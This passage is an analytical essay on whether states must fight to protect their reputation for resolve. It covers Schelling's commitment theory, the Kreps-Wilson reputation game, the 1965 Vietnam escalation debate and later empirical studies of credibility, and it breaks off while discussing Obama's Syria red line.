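The best-known version of this argument comes from *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling noted that some threats need no proof. Nobody doubted that the United States would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would defend France. A country that threatens to fight abroad has to do more to make others believe it.

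Schelling's next premise was that rivals have to predict what a government will do, because often the government itself does not know. He thought that in May 1950, a month before North Korea invaded the South, nobody could have confidently guessed how Washington would respond to an invasion. Governments face too many possible crises to decide in advance how to handle each one. A rival therefore has to work from whatever it can observe, including how the government behaved in past crises.

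The argument depends mainly on the premise that rivals generalise from one place to another. Schelling called this the interdependence of commitments. Washington was in effect telling Moscow that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise Moscow would not believe it would react in another. If so, a retreat gives up the place itself and also weakens every other promise that rests on the same belief. Some of those promises protect very important places, so it can make sense to fight for a place that is worthless in itself.

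Schelling showed the logic at its strongest by imagining that the United States let the Soviet Union have California. The United States could not then persuade the Soviets that it would fight for Oregon or Florida, or defend a line at the Mississippi. If it did fight when they tried to take Texas, they could fairly complain that it had misled them.

The example works because California and Texas obviously belong to the same class. Schelling thought a patron tries to give certain places abroad some of California's status, but he doubted it could do so at will. He did not think the United States could identify itself with Pakistan as closely as with Britain, however many treaties it signed with Pakistan. He also warned that Congress would "cheapen the currency" if it promised to defend every small piece of the world. His argument therefore implies that a patron need not fight everywhere but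 should be careful about which places it puts in the same class as its vital interests, because it may later have to fight for all of them.

Schelling cared most about a state's reputation with its rival. He wrote that it would be bad if Europeans or Asians thought Americans cowardly, but far worse if Soviet leaders stopped believing American threats. His most vivid example, however, concerns allies. After Rome had failed to save the Spanish town of Saguntum from Hannibal, the Romans asked another Spanish people, the Volciani, to join them against Carthage. The Volciani told them to look for allies where nobody had heard of Saguntum.

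Schelling's account of Berlin partly undercuts officials' later use of his argument. The about 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but no president could have ignored their deaths. Schelling considered this commitment credible because the United States had no way out of it. If so, its credibility did not depend much on what Americans had done in Asia. A patron can protect a vital place by stationing soldiers there, and then has less need to prove its resolve by fighting for a place it does not value.

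### The chain-store game

The economist Reinhard Selten found a problem with this kind of reasoning in 1978. He imagined a chain store with branches in several towns, each with a local rival who might open a competing shop. Selten showed that if everyone is rational and knows what everyone else wants, the chain cannot frighten off later rivals by starting a ruinous price war against the first, even though that seems the obvious strategy.

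In the Cold War, the chain store can represent a patron defending a series of clients, and the local rivals can represent a series of challenges. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the payoffs for each challenge, where b is between 0 and 1 and a is greater than 1.

| What happens | Challenger's payoff | Weak defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | a |
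| Challenger enters, defender gives in | b | 0 |
| Challenger enters, defender fights | b − 1 | −1 |

This defender is weak, meaning that once a challenger has entered, the defender does better by giving in than by fighting. Its only possible reason to fight is to build a reputation that deters later challengers. At the last challenge there are no later challengers to deter, so the defender gives in, and the last challenger, who can work this out, enters. At the second-to-last challenge, the defender knows that the last challenger will enter whatever it does now, so it gives in there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier challenge, back to the first. So if everyone knows the defender is weak, it never fights and every challenger enters.

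Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having challengers believe there is a small chance, p, that the defender is tough. A tough defender prefers fighting to giving in and will fight every time. A weak defender can now gain by fighting, because challengers may mistake it for a tough one. Once it gives in, everyone knows it is weak, and every later challenger enters.

The last challenger is the easiest case. A tough defender will fight him and a weak one will not, so entering is worth b − p to him on average, and he stays out if p is greater than b. The challenger before him faces a harder problem, because a weak defender may fight in order to look tough. Kreps and Wilson show that it will do so just often enough that, after a fight, the last challenger puts the chance of toughness at exactly b and is indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising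 a probability in the light of new evidence, the total chance of a fight is then p/b. The second-to-last challenger stays out if this is greater than b, which means if p is greater than b². Each further challenge adds another power of b. With n challenges left, a challenger stays out as long as

p > bⁿ.

Suppose that b is 0.5, that challengers see a 10 percent chance that the defender is tough, and that ten challenges lie ahead.

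| Challenges left | bⁿ | What the challenger does when p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | Stays out |
| 7 | 0.8% | Stays out |
| 5 | 3.1% | Stays out |
| 4 | 6.3% | Stays out |
| 3 | 12.5% | Enters |

The first seven challengers stay out, although they all know the defender is probably weak. The eighth enters, and a weak defender fights one time in three. If it fights, the ninth challenger raises his estimate of the chance that the defender is tough from 10 to 25 percent and is undecided about entering. If it gives in, the last two challengers both enter. On average, a weak defender collects 7a over the whole game, where a is its payoff each time a challenger stays out. A defender known to be weak would collect nothing.

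The result holds even when challengers are much surer that the defender is weak. With more than ten challenges to go, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender is tough is enough to deter the next challenger. Similar results can hold even if every challenger knows that the defender is weak, as long as they are not sure the others know it. However, a defender that discounts later payoffs heavily enough gives in at the first challenge.

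The game gives Schelling's argument a firm logical basis, but it describes successful deterrence better than it describes the war in Vietnam. In the game, the first seven challengers stay out, so the defender keeps its reputation without having to fight them. In Vietnam, the challenger had already entered and kept fighting. Kreps and Wilson's second model fits this better because the defender is also unsure whether the challenger is a strong type, one that gains from entering even if it has to fight. Each side then keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, and both can suffer losses for a long time. A weak defender facing a strong challenger eventually gives in, after suffering losses in the earlier fighting.

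### Is resolve a single trait?

In Kreps and Wilson's game, the defender is either tough at every challenge or weak at all of them. This is the most important assumption when applying the game to the Cold War, because it allows a fight in one place to frighten a challenger in another.

Suppose instead that toughness depends on the place, and that the defender has a separate 10 percent chance of being tough in each. Challengers then learn nothing about the second client from a fight over the first. Each expects to gain 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by entering, so all ten enter. A weak defender has no reason to fight any of them. Deterrence never succeeds, whereas it succeeded seven times in the earlier case with the same payoffs and the same 10 percent chance.

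The United States in the 1960s was between these two cases. Its willingness to fight must have depended partly on things that were the same everywhere, such as the president's character and the public's patience. It also depended on how much Washington valued the place, and it valued West Germany much more than Laos. The more resolve varies with the value of the place, the less a rival can learn about a country's resolve in one place from its actions in another.

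What a rival learns from a retreat also depends on what a tough government would have done. In the game, a tough defender never gives in, so giving in proves that the defender is weak. But a tough government might well have abandoned Quemoy because it was not worth a war, and then abandoning it would have proved little. This complicates the case for fighting over a worthless place. The less a place is worth, the more resolve a fight over it shows, since only a very determined government would bother, but a retreat also reveals less unless the government has promised not to retreat.

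### Vietnam, Angola and Central America

The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, describe how often officials worried about humiliation in the spring and summer of 1965. In the passage reproduced in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, they single out John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, as the official who put it most starkly. On 24 March, two weeks after the first American combat units landed, McNaughton drafted a plan for his superior, Robert McNamara. Hostos Community College's *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965) gives the full text, in which he assigned weights to American aims:

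- **70 percent:** to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage the American reputation as a guarantor.
- **20 percent:** to keep South Vietnam, and then neighbouring territory, out of Chinese hands.
- **10 percent:** to let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better and freer life.

He added that the aim was not to "help a friend". On a literal reading of his weights, most of the reason for the war would have disappeared if no other government had drawn conclusions from a defeat, and the domino theory accounted for at most a fifth of it. The weights are one official's rough numbers in a first draft, and he did not explain how he arrived at them. But they show how far a senior planner could separate the purpose of the war from the country where it was fought.

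McNaughton thought the United States could protect its reputation without winning. However badly things went in Southeast Asia, he wrote, it had to come out as a "good doctor" that had kept its promises, taken risks, suffered casualties and badly hurt the enemy. His audience was wider than Schelling's. It included the communists and the allies, but also the South Vietnamese, whose morale needed bolstering, and the American public, which had to support risking American lives.

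In case the effort failed, McNaughton listed ways to limit the damage. Washington could publicise the special difficulties of South Vietnam, such as its long, porous borders, its lack of experienced administrators and the mess the French had left. It could use the next coup or anti-American outburst in Saigon as an occasion to leave. McNaughton was assuming that observers would distinguish Vietnam from other places if given good reasons. If he was right, the 70 percent was partly in Washington's control, and an official who favoured withdrawal could have begun making the case for Vietnam's uniqueness at once.

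American officials still reasoned this way after the defeat in Vietnam. In 1975 Portugal gave up its colony of Angola, where three armed movements were fighting for power. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed one, and the CIA secretly funded the other two until Congress moved to cut off the money that winter. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told a Senate subcommittee in January 1976 that direct American interests in Angola were modest and that the main issue was whether the United States still had the resolve to act as a great power. He said the Soviet Union had never before moved militarily at such a distance to impose a government of its choice, and would expect to be able to do it again if the United States did nothing.

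Kissinger's case for aid in Angola was stronger than the case for Vietnam in one respect, because he argued that a new kind of Soviet action would set a precedent, which is close to Schelling's idea of crossing into a new class of aggression. But it was weaker in that the American aid had been secret, so Washington had no public promise to keep. By telling the Senate that the world would judge the United States by Angola, just as Congress was refusing to fund the aid, Kissinger risked causing some of the damage he was warning about.

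In April 1983 President Ronald Reagan applied the argument to Central America, asking a joint session of Congress for more aid to the region. El Salvador's government was fighting leftist rebels, and a revolutionary government ruled Nicaragua. Reagan first pointed out that El Salvador was closer to Texas than Texas was to Massachusetts. He then argued that if the United States could not defend itself there, it could not expect to prevail elsewhere, and "our credibility would collapse, our alliances would crumble".

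In 1984 Reagan asked for about $600 million for the whole region, which he said was less than a tenth of what Americans would spend that year on coin-operated video games. He also ruled out sending combat troops. These limits are hard to reconcile with the stakes he described. If the whole alliance system had depended on El Salvador, saving it would have been worth far more than $600 million. An observer in Moscow could reasonably have judged American resolve more by what Reagan was willing to spend than by what he said was at stake.

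### How a promise creates the stake

A patron whose reputation depends partly on keeping its promises can give itself a new reason to fight by making a promise, and this is often why it makes one. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution authorising the president to defend Formosa, and the Senate approved a defence treaty. Schelling thought their main purpose was to deepen the American obligation in front of the Chinese and the Russians, so that the United States could no longer back down without an intolerable loss of reputation. He considered reassuring Chiang and announcing an existing obligation to be secondary.

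A public promise to defend a small state can benefit its patron if it deters rivals. Suppose the state is worth 1 to the patron, and a rival has a 50 percent chance of taking it if the patron says nothing. The expected loss is 0.5. If the patron publicly promises to defend the state, losing it would also mean a loss of 9 in reputation. The total at stake is then 10, so the promise reduces the expected loss only if it brings the chance of losing the state below 5 percent. A firm promise might do that for a well-defended client, but probably not for one that is already losing a civil war.

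If the rival attacks anyway, the patron has reason to spend up to 10 to save something worth 1. Officials who then say that the country's reputation is at stake are correct. But it is at stake because of the promise, so it can't also be the reason for making the promise, and it isn't a good reason to make the promise bigger when the client is losing.

American officials understood that this had happened in Vietnam. Vancouver Island University's *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* reproduces part of a 1964 policy paper that predicted serious consequences across Asia if South Vietnam fell. According to the policy paper, all of these would probably have followed even without such heavy American involvement. But American involvement since 1954, and especially since 1961, made the impact worse because the rest of the world now saw Vietnam as a test of whether the United States could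 help a country defeat a communist insurgency. In June 1964, CIA analysts gave the same reason for expecting a defeat to be so damaging.

Officials continued to raise the stakes in public. *Pentagon Papers Part V A Vol IID* collects their statements. In one, Johnson listed four themes of his policy, the first being that America keeps her word. In another, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that withdrawal would cause "a drastic loss of confidence" in the free world's will to oppose aggression. Such statements may have made the American threat more believable in Hanoi, but with them officials also told every other government to interpret a withdrawal as a failure of resolve.

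Sending troops had a similar effect. McNaughton wrote that a large deployment would "firm up" the commitment in the eyes of communists, allies and neutrals, but that the troops would be difficult to take out without admitting defeat. The advantage and the drawback had the same source, because a commitment impresses others by being hard to abandon.

A patron can also acquire a commitment it never wanted. Schelling thought the United States might have preferred Quemoy to fall in 1949, before anyone connected it with American promises. By 1958 John Foster Dulles was saying that Washington could not risk leaving the island under pressure. Chiang had made sure of this by moving many of his best troops there, where they could not easily have escaped an attack. The United States would have had to rescue them or watch its ally suffer a disaster. Beijing also kept up enough military pressure to make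 any withdrawal look like a retreat.

Schelling did not think a government could talk its way out of such a commitment, because a promise that words could cancel would be worthless. But he thought preparation could limit the damage. East Germany's construction of the Berlin Wall in 1961 embarrassed Washington because people had expected the United States to respond. If American officials had always planned not to oppose a wall, and had avoided claims that seemed inconsistent with one, they would have disappointed fewer people.

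### George Ball's objection

By the summer of 1965, South Vietnam was losing the war, and Johnson had to decide whether to send far more troops. Among his senior advisers on Vietnam, only George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued for getting out. Ball accepted that credibility mattered but thought fighting a losing war would damage it more than leaving.

Ball (1965), in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, argued that no number of American troops could guarantee victory in a jungle war among people who would not cooperate with them. Once those troops had suffered heavy casualties, the United States would have started "a well-nigh irreversible process". It would be too deeply involved to stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation, which Ball thought more likely than success. He believed that his colleagues had greatly exaggerated the harm a compromise would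 do. If Washington compromised before it committed large forces to combat, it could accept some short-term damage and avoid a long-term catastrophe. He added in a companion paper, Teaching American History's *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, that wider bombing of the North would isolate the United States from its allies.

Rusk gave the opposing view in *Paper by Secretary of State Rusk*, also dated 1 July. He called the integrity of the American commitment "the principal pillar of peace throughout the world". If it became unreliable, he argued, the communist states would draw conclusions that would almost certainly lead to a catastrophic war. He also disputed Ball's premise that the war was being lost. He thought the Viet Cong, the communist fighters in the South, could disrupt the country but not occupy and organise it.

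Ball and Johnson argued the point in person on 21 July. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, Ball went through the likely effects of a withdrawal on Asia, country by country. Thailand would be the main problem, though he thought the United States might be able to make a stand there. He said the Japanese thought the United States was propping up a lifeless government and would rather see it cut its losses than fight a long war. Johnson asked whether all those countries would not call the United States a paper tiger if it broke the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would be a worse blow if the mightiest power in the world proved unable to defeat guerrillas. He added later that Western Europeans were concerned with their own security, so they cared about American troops in Berlin, not in Vietnam.

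Ball's colleagues were not persuaded. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, granted that much of Ball's analysis was correct. But he said withdrawal would be a radical change, contrary to everything the government had said and done, and that Ball gave no weight to the enemy's losses. Rusk said that if the communists found out the United States would not see its commitment through, he did not know where they would stop. Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared leaving to the appeasement at Munich and thought it would make a third world war more likely. Johnson later gave a similar reason in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, saying he had expected a retreat to bring trouble in the Middle East, Europe, Africa and Latin America as well as Asia.

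Much of the disagreement comes down to two quantities. Let L be the damage to the American reputation from leaving early, H the damage from losing after a long war, and w the chance of winning. If victory would do the reputation no harm, fighting is better for it on average only when

(1 − w)H < L, or w > 1 − L/H.

Ball thought that fighting and losing would damage a government's reputation more than leaving early, because leaving shows only that it was unwilling to fight for one place, while losing shows that it cannot win. If losing does twice as much damage, fighting makes sense only when the chance of winning is above 50 percent. That July, McNaughton put the chance of a win by 1968 at only 50-50, even with 200,000 to 400,000 American troops, according to Famous Trials' excerpt. At those odds, the expected damage to reputation would be the same whether the government fought or left, and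 fighting would also cause deaths.

McNaughton's "good doctor" argument implies the opposite, that H is smaller than L, because observers give credit for effort. Fighting would then be better for the reputation whatever the chance of winning. Rusk and Bundy did not need to go this far, since they were more hopeful about the war. But none of them gave Ball much evidence about how other governments would compare an early withdrawal with a late defeat. Ball at least cited what the Japanese and Europeans were thinking. His case was weaker on Moscow and Beijing. He said less about their reactions, which worried Rusk most.

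Ball and his opponents agreed on one way out. Rusk accepted that the United States would have to leave if the South Vietnamese asked it to. Ball wanted to prompt that request by making demands Saigon could not accept, though he expected Hanoi to take control of the country afterward. McNaughton had considered something similar in March. If an invitation to leave would have spared the American reputation, then the American promise was narrower than Rusk's language about the pillar of peace suggested, and the damage from withdrawing depended heavily on how the withdrawal looked.

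According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5* (2011), the debate that summer was less about strategy than about objectives. Once the others had agreed neither to leave nor to settle for a stalemate, sending 44 battalions made more sense than sending 17. On 28 July Johnson announced that American forces in Vietnam would rise to 125,000, with more to follow when needed.

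## Whether rivals and allies judge a state by its past retreats

### What Soviet observers learned from American defeats

In the debates of July 1965, Rusk worried most about what Moscow and Beijing would conclude from an American retreat. Neither he nor Ball had much evidence about this. The political scientist Ted Hopf later gathered evidence on Moscow's views for *Peripheral Visions* (1994), which studies what Soviet leaders and foreign policy experts said after American defeats and victories in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. He examined how they expected other states in the region to behave, and what they inferred about American resolve in other peripheral places and in strategic areas such as Western Europe.

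If Rusk was right, each Soviet gain should have lowered Soviet estimates of American resolve, and each loss should have raised them. The gains Hopf studied were in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, and Iran and Nicaragua, where revolutions overthrew pro-American rulers in 1979. The losses were the 1966 coup against Ghana's pro-Soviet president, Kwame Nkrumah, the setbacks to Soviet influence in the Middle East between 1967 and 1980, and the American invasion of the small Caribbean island of Grenada in 1983.

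Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions from American conduct in the periphery about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Two of his critics, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, describe his result this way in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). After Vietnam, Soviet leaders were mainly puzzled that the Americans had sacrificed so many lives for a war they had clearly lost, according to the journalist Max Fisher in *The Credibility Trap* (2016). Vietnam should have been the easiest case for Rusk's view, because it was the largest and most public American defeat. Washington had also assumed that confronting Moscow in distant places would reassure its main allies, but Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982, thought it did the opposite.

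Soviet observers did learn from American successes, but Hopf argues that they drew far more discouraging lessons from American aid and diplomacy in the Middle East than from the invasion of Grenada. This is plausible, since everyone already knew that the United States could overrun a tiny island near its coast. But Egypt had been Moscow's most important Arab client, and it changed sides for its own reasons, which suggested that other clients might do the same.

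Hopf worked largely from Soviet officials' public statements, which they had reasons to shade. An official who wanted better relations with Washington would not have called the Americans cowards. Soviet officials may also have been poor learners. Writers in Soviet newspapers and journals drew more than 70 different lessons from Vietnam, and the most common ones would not have given the leadership reason to avoid invading Afghanistan. If Soviet observers could miss the plainest lesson of the war, ideology may partly explain their silence about American resolve. But this would not help Rusk's case much, since fighting to show resolve is wasted effort if the intended audience doesn't take in the message.

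Other scholars think Moscow did draw the conclusion Washington feared, at least about the periphery. In *Credibility Matters*, Brands, Edelman and Mahnken cite Kathryn Cochran's finding that the withdrawal from Vietnam encouraged Soviet and Cuban advances in places like Angola. This is compatible with Hopf's finding about Europe. A president who wanted to fight in Angola in 1975 needed the support of the same Congress and public that had just tired of Vietnam. Vietnam was therefore a good guide to what he could do there, but not to what he would do in West Germany, where an American army stood in the way of any attack.

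### Why an ally's retreat may look worse than a rival's

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer gave a psychological explanation for why retreats might do so little harm. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other person's character, and behaviour they like to the circumstances. Only when they attribute it to character do they have a reason to expect the same behaviour next time. A state's rivals welcome its retreat, so they should attribute it to circumstances and not expect another, while its allies, who dislike the retreat, should attribute it to character.

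| Who acts | If it stands firm | If it backs down |
|---|---|---|
| A rival | Observers blame its character and expect firmness again | Observers credit the circumstances and expect nothing in particular |
| An ally | Observers credit the circumstances and expect nothing in particular | Observers blame its character and expect weakness again |

Mercer tested his theory on the crises over Morocco and Bosnia before the First World War. In 1909 Russia gave way over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia after Germany backed the Austrians. Mercer's theory predicts that German leaders would attribute the retreat to Russia's circumstances, such as its recent defeat by Japan, and would not count on another. He concluded that a state can earn a reputation among its rivals for resolve but not for lacking it.

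This argument has a gap, because observers who explain a retreat by circumstances can still expect another one if those circumstances last. Russia, for example, was too weak to fight over Bosnia in 1909, and it was also too weak to fight over anything else that year. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that Mercer's case studies can't rule out such inferences.

If Mercer is right, American officials had less to fear from Moscow than from their allies, whereas Schelling worried more about Moscow. But Mercer's theory depends on what observers wanted. Allies who wanted the United States to cut its losses in Vietnam, as Ball said the Japanese did, would have welcomed a withdrawal and attributed it to the hopeless state of South Vietnam. They would have disliked a decision to keep fighting and might have taken it as evidence of poor American judgment.

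### Munich, Berlin and Cuba

Daryl Press of Dartmouth argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis pay little attention to a rival's record of keeping its word. They believe a threat if they think the rival has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, even if it has bluffed before. Press concluded that countries that had fought wars to build a reputation for resolve had wasted thousands of lives.

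In one test, Press examined German thinking before the Second World War. Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938, then promised the next year to defend Poland. If states judge each other by past conduct, the Germans should have dismissed this promise because of Munich, but Press found no evidence that they reasoned this way. Hitler's remark to his generals in August 1939 that he had seen his enemies at Munich, and that they were worms, fits poorly with this finding. But Hitler had a better reason for confidence that week, since he was about to sign a pact with Stalin that left Poland with no powerful neighbour on its side.

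Berlin is a cleaner test. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly threatened to force Western troops out of West Berlin, then backed down. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials had good reason to think he was bluffing, but in Fisher's account of Press's argument, they still took his threats very seriously.

This is good evidence that a few retreats don't destroy a nuclear power's credibility, but they may still have weakened Khrushchev's. Kennedy's advisers could have thought him half as likely to act as before and still have been frightened, because misjudging him could have led to nuclear war. Press studied how Americans judged Khrushchev, while Danielle Lupton, whose research Brands and colleagues cite, studied how Khrushchev judged Kennedy. She found that Kennedy's weak handling of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 encouraged Khrushchev to bully him at their summit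 that year. Kennedy's conduct there and his response to the Berlin Wall then influenced Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba.

Frank Harvey and John Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, object that Hopf, Mercer and Press all refuted a theory that hardly anyone holds. They write that no serious deterrence theorist thinks past behaviour alone determines credibility, or that a state should fight for its reputation regardless of the military balance and the interests involved. Their objection is fair to the theorists but less convincing as a defence of policy, because officials sometimes talked as though abandoning one commitment would discredit all the others, as Reagan did over Central America. Anyone who believed him could still learn from a finding that commitments are only loosely connected.

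A state's power also depends on its leader's political ability to act. McManus (2017), in *Statements of Resolve*, coded public statements by American presidents and studied three Cold War conflicts. She found that statements of resolve could make an adversary give way, but only when the president had the military means and enough support at home to follow through. By this standard, Johnson's and Nixon's firm language on Vietnam became less useful as public support for the war fell.

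### What studies of crises can miss

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. They argue that a rival learns a state's interests partly from its past conduct, so power and interests are not real alternatives to reputation. If Britain gives up one colony after another without a fight, a rival may conclude that Britain does not care much about colonies. When the rival's leaders later discuss British policy towards another colony, they may say only that Britain has little interest in it. A historian reading the minutes would attribute this view to interests and miss that it came from Britain's past retreats.

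This can explain why leaders seldom mention the past, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. If a statement about interests may also be an implicit statement about reputation, the lack of references to the past in the archives is only weak evidence against the theory. It needs another test, such as whether behaviour changes after a retreat.

A reputation can also determine which crises happen. Scholars call this a selection effect, because the crises available for study are not a random sample of the quarrels that might have become crises. Suppose 100 governments have a quarrel with a state that has never backed down. Ten of them care enough to challenge it anyway, and the state prevails in five of those crises. After it retreats somewhere, the same ten challenge it with the same results, but 20 others that care less now challenge it too, and it prevails against 12 of them. The retreat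 has seriously harmed the state by tripling the number of crises it faces. Yet its success rate has risen from 50 to 57 percent, so a scholar who compared only the crises would conclude that the retreat had done no harm.

Some of the best-known evidence against reputation is open to this objection. In a 1984 study that Fisher cites, Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined dozens of cases between 1900 and 1980 and found no systematic link between a defender's success at deterrence and its firmness in earlier crises. This doesn't settle whether less firm defenders faced more crises. A rival that thinks a state is weak may also demand more, and the state may then resist as often as a stronger one would.

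The Falklands War of 1982 shows how a study of the crisis alone could miss the influence of past retreats. Argentina's military rulers seized the islands expecting Britain not to fight. Before the invasion, their foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned that Britain had preferred to negotiate ever since its humiliation at Suez in 1956, and had recently abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. During the crisis, Argentine officials kept saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but they did not mention Suez or Rhodesia.

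In *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add the example of Saddam Hussein, who believed that Americans could not bear heavy casualties. He cited their withdrawal from Lebanon after a bombing killed American marines in 1983. Later American caution in Somalia and Kosovo reinforced this belief, which helps explain why he stood firm in 2003.

Argentina's rulers and Saddam Hussein both applied lessons from one region to another, as Schelling would have expected, and both were wrong. Britain retook the Falklands, and the United States overthrew Saddam. If the British and American records of retreat mattered, it was because they misled a rival into a war that a more accurate guess would have prevented. But the evidence in both cases comes partly from the leaders' own accounts of their reasoning, and a government that has already decided to act can always find precedents.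 Argentina's rulers also hoped that a popular war would help them at home.

### Counting the challenges

To avoid the selection problem, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted how often countries faced new challenges. They used 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to war. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently backed down.

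They coded a country as having a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it used force and won. They left out ambiguous outcomes, such as that of the 1973 war, which Egypt lost but impressed observers by daring to fight. A country's score was 1 in the year after a retreat and fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero.

They also tried a score that took account of all a country's recent disputes. Each dispute k years ago has a weight of 1 − k/10, and the score is

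(weighted retreats − weighted victories) / (weighted total of all disputes).

Suppose a country retreated two years ago, fought to a stalemate five years ago and won six years ago. The weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so its score is (0.8 − 0.4)/1.7, or about 0.24. Scores run from −1 for a country that always fights and wins to 1 for a country that always yields. The results were much the same with either measure.

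A country that had backed down the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not done so for ten years. Part of this gap arose because some countries get into more disputes of every kind, so they both yield and face challenges more often. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found that a recent retreat more than doubled the risk after controlling for this tendency and for military strength, distance, alliances and democracy.

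| Comparison | Difference in the risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Retreat last year against no retreat in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the rival the country had yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| Retreat over territory last year, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years against a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

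The 60 percent figure matters most for the Cold War argument because it measures what bystanders do. It supports Schelling's claim that a retreat in front of one rival can invite challenges from others, though the effect on them is weaker than on the original rival. Retreats over other issues had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges than retreats over territory, too small for Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo to be confident that it existed. A change of leader did not eliminate the effect of an earlier retreat.

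In *The Credibility Myth Revisited*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that none of this measures reputation, since a reputation is a belief and the data cover only actions. A country might yield because it is in trouble, then face further challenges because the trouble continues. The controls for strength address part of this problem, and one version of the analysis also removes permanent differences between pairs of countries by comparing each pair only with itself over time. Neither step removes temporary weaknesses that rivals can see but the data do not include, such as a divided government. In her longer reply in War on the Rocks, she explains that she had tested a narrower claim, that failing to carry out one threat makes the next one ineffective. She found that it does not, and this could be correct even if retreats also lead to more challenges.

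The results also fit Vietnam imperfectly, because the strongest evidence is about whether to give in before any fighting starts. By 1965 American aircraft were bombing the North and American troops were fighting in the South, so neither the withdrawal Ball wanted nor the one Nixon carried out would count as yielding without force under the main definition. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also tried broader definitions that include countries that fought and lost, and found an effect that was sometimes weaker.

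The harm from a retreat depends on the starting risk as well as on how much the retreat multiplies it. These disputes averaged 12 or 13 a year worldwide, so the chance that any one country would challenge any other was usually small. If a retreat doubles that chance in the first year and the effect then fades evenly over a decade, the extra risk adds up to about five and a half years' worth of the ordinary risk. For bystanders, a 60 percent increase adds up to about 3.3 years' worth. Most of the extra disputes would be threats and border incidents, although the pattern also held for disputes in which people died. A government could reasonably make some sacrifice to avoid this added risk, but the risk would not easily justify a war on the scale of Vietnam unless the extra challenges were likely to be very dangerous.

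### What people infer when researchers ask them

Experiments can measure beliefs directly, which Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could not do with their data. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a description at once. American participants read about a crisis between two unnamed countries and judged how resolved the countries were. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could separate the effect of a country's past conduct from those of its military power, stakes and signals.

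All four cues mattered, which counts against both the view that people ignore the past and the view that the past outweighs everything else. Kertzer and colleagues call ordinary citizens "intuitive deterrence theorists" because they use the same cues that deterrence theory recommends. Participants considered democracies less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision makers agreed with the public about democracies and costly signals.

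This kind of experiment probably makes past conduct more prominent than it is in real life. Participants read a country's record alongside descriptions of its army and interests, whereas a foreign minister has to remember the record, decide which episodes are relevant and find time to think about them. The countries in the experiment also have no names, so participants have no existing feelings about them.

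For *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (2026), Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues asked about a real country, China, in a 2022 survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries in and around Asia. Respondents imagined a fatal accident between their own country's forces and China's, followed by a Chinese demand to arrest the commander on their side. On average, they thought that if their government refused, there was a 64.2 percent chance that China would use force, a 64.4 percent chance that it would impose serious economic punishment and a 47.4 percent chance that it would back down.

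China's record does not explain these answers very well. Respondents thought force and economic punishment almost equally likely, although China has often punished countries economically in recent years and has fought no large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Respondents in the three countries that Chubb and colleagues classed as past targets of Chinese force also did not expect more force than respondents elsewhere. The estimates were 68.0 percent in Vietnam, 63.3 percent in the Philippines and 57.9 percent in India, and their simple average is slightly below that of the other eight countries. Differences between the countries could hide an effect, since the Indian scenario took place on a land border and most of the others at sea.

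Perceived power had a clearer influence. People who considered China militarily strong put the chance of force almost six points higher than other respondents. Dislike of China predicted higher estimates of its resolve about as well as perceived strength did, which fits Mercer's idea that people attribute a rival's firmness to its character. It also suggests that a patron's displays of toughness may impress its enemies more than its friends.

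Chubb and colleagues report a 2025 experiment by Wayne and co-authors in which groups tended to see an adversary as more resolute than individuals did. Governments usually make such judgments in groups, so studies of individuals may underestimate how resolute rivals look to one another.

### When observers disagree about what happened

A state gets a reputation for retreating only if observers agree that it retreated, and often they do not. In 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war a "red line". A year later the Syrian army killed about 1,400 people with sarin gas near Damascus. Obama prepared air strikes but called them off when Syria, under Russian pressure, agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

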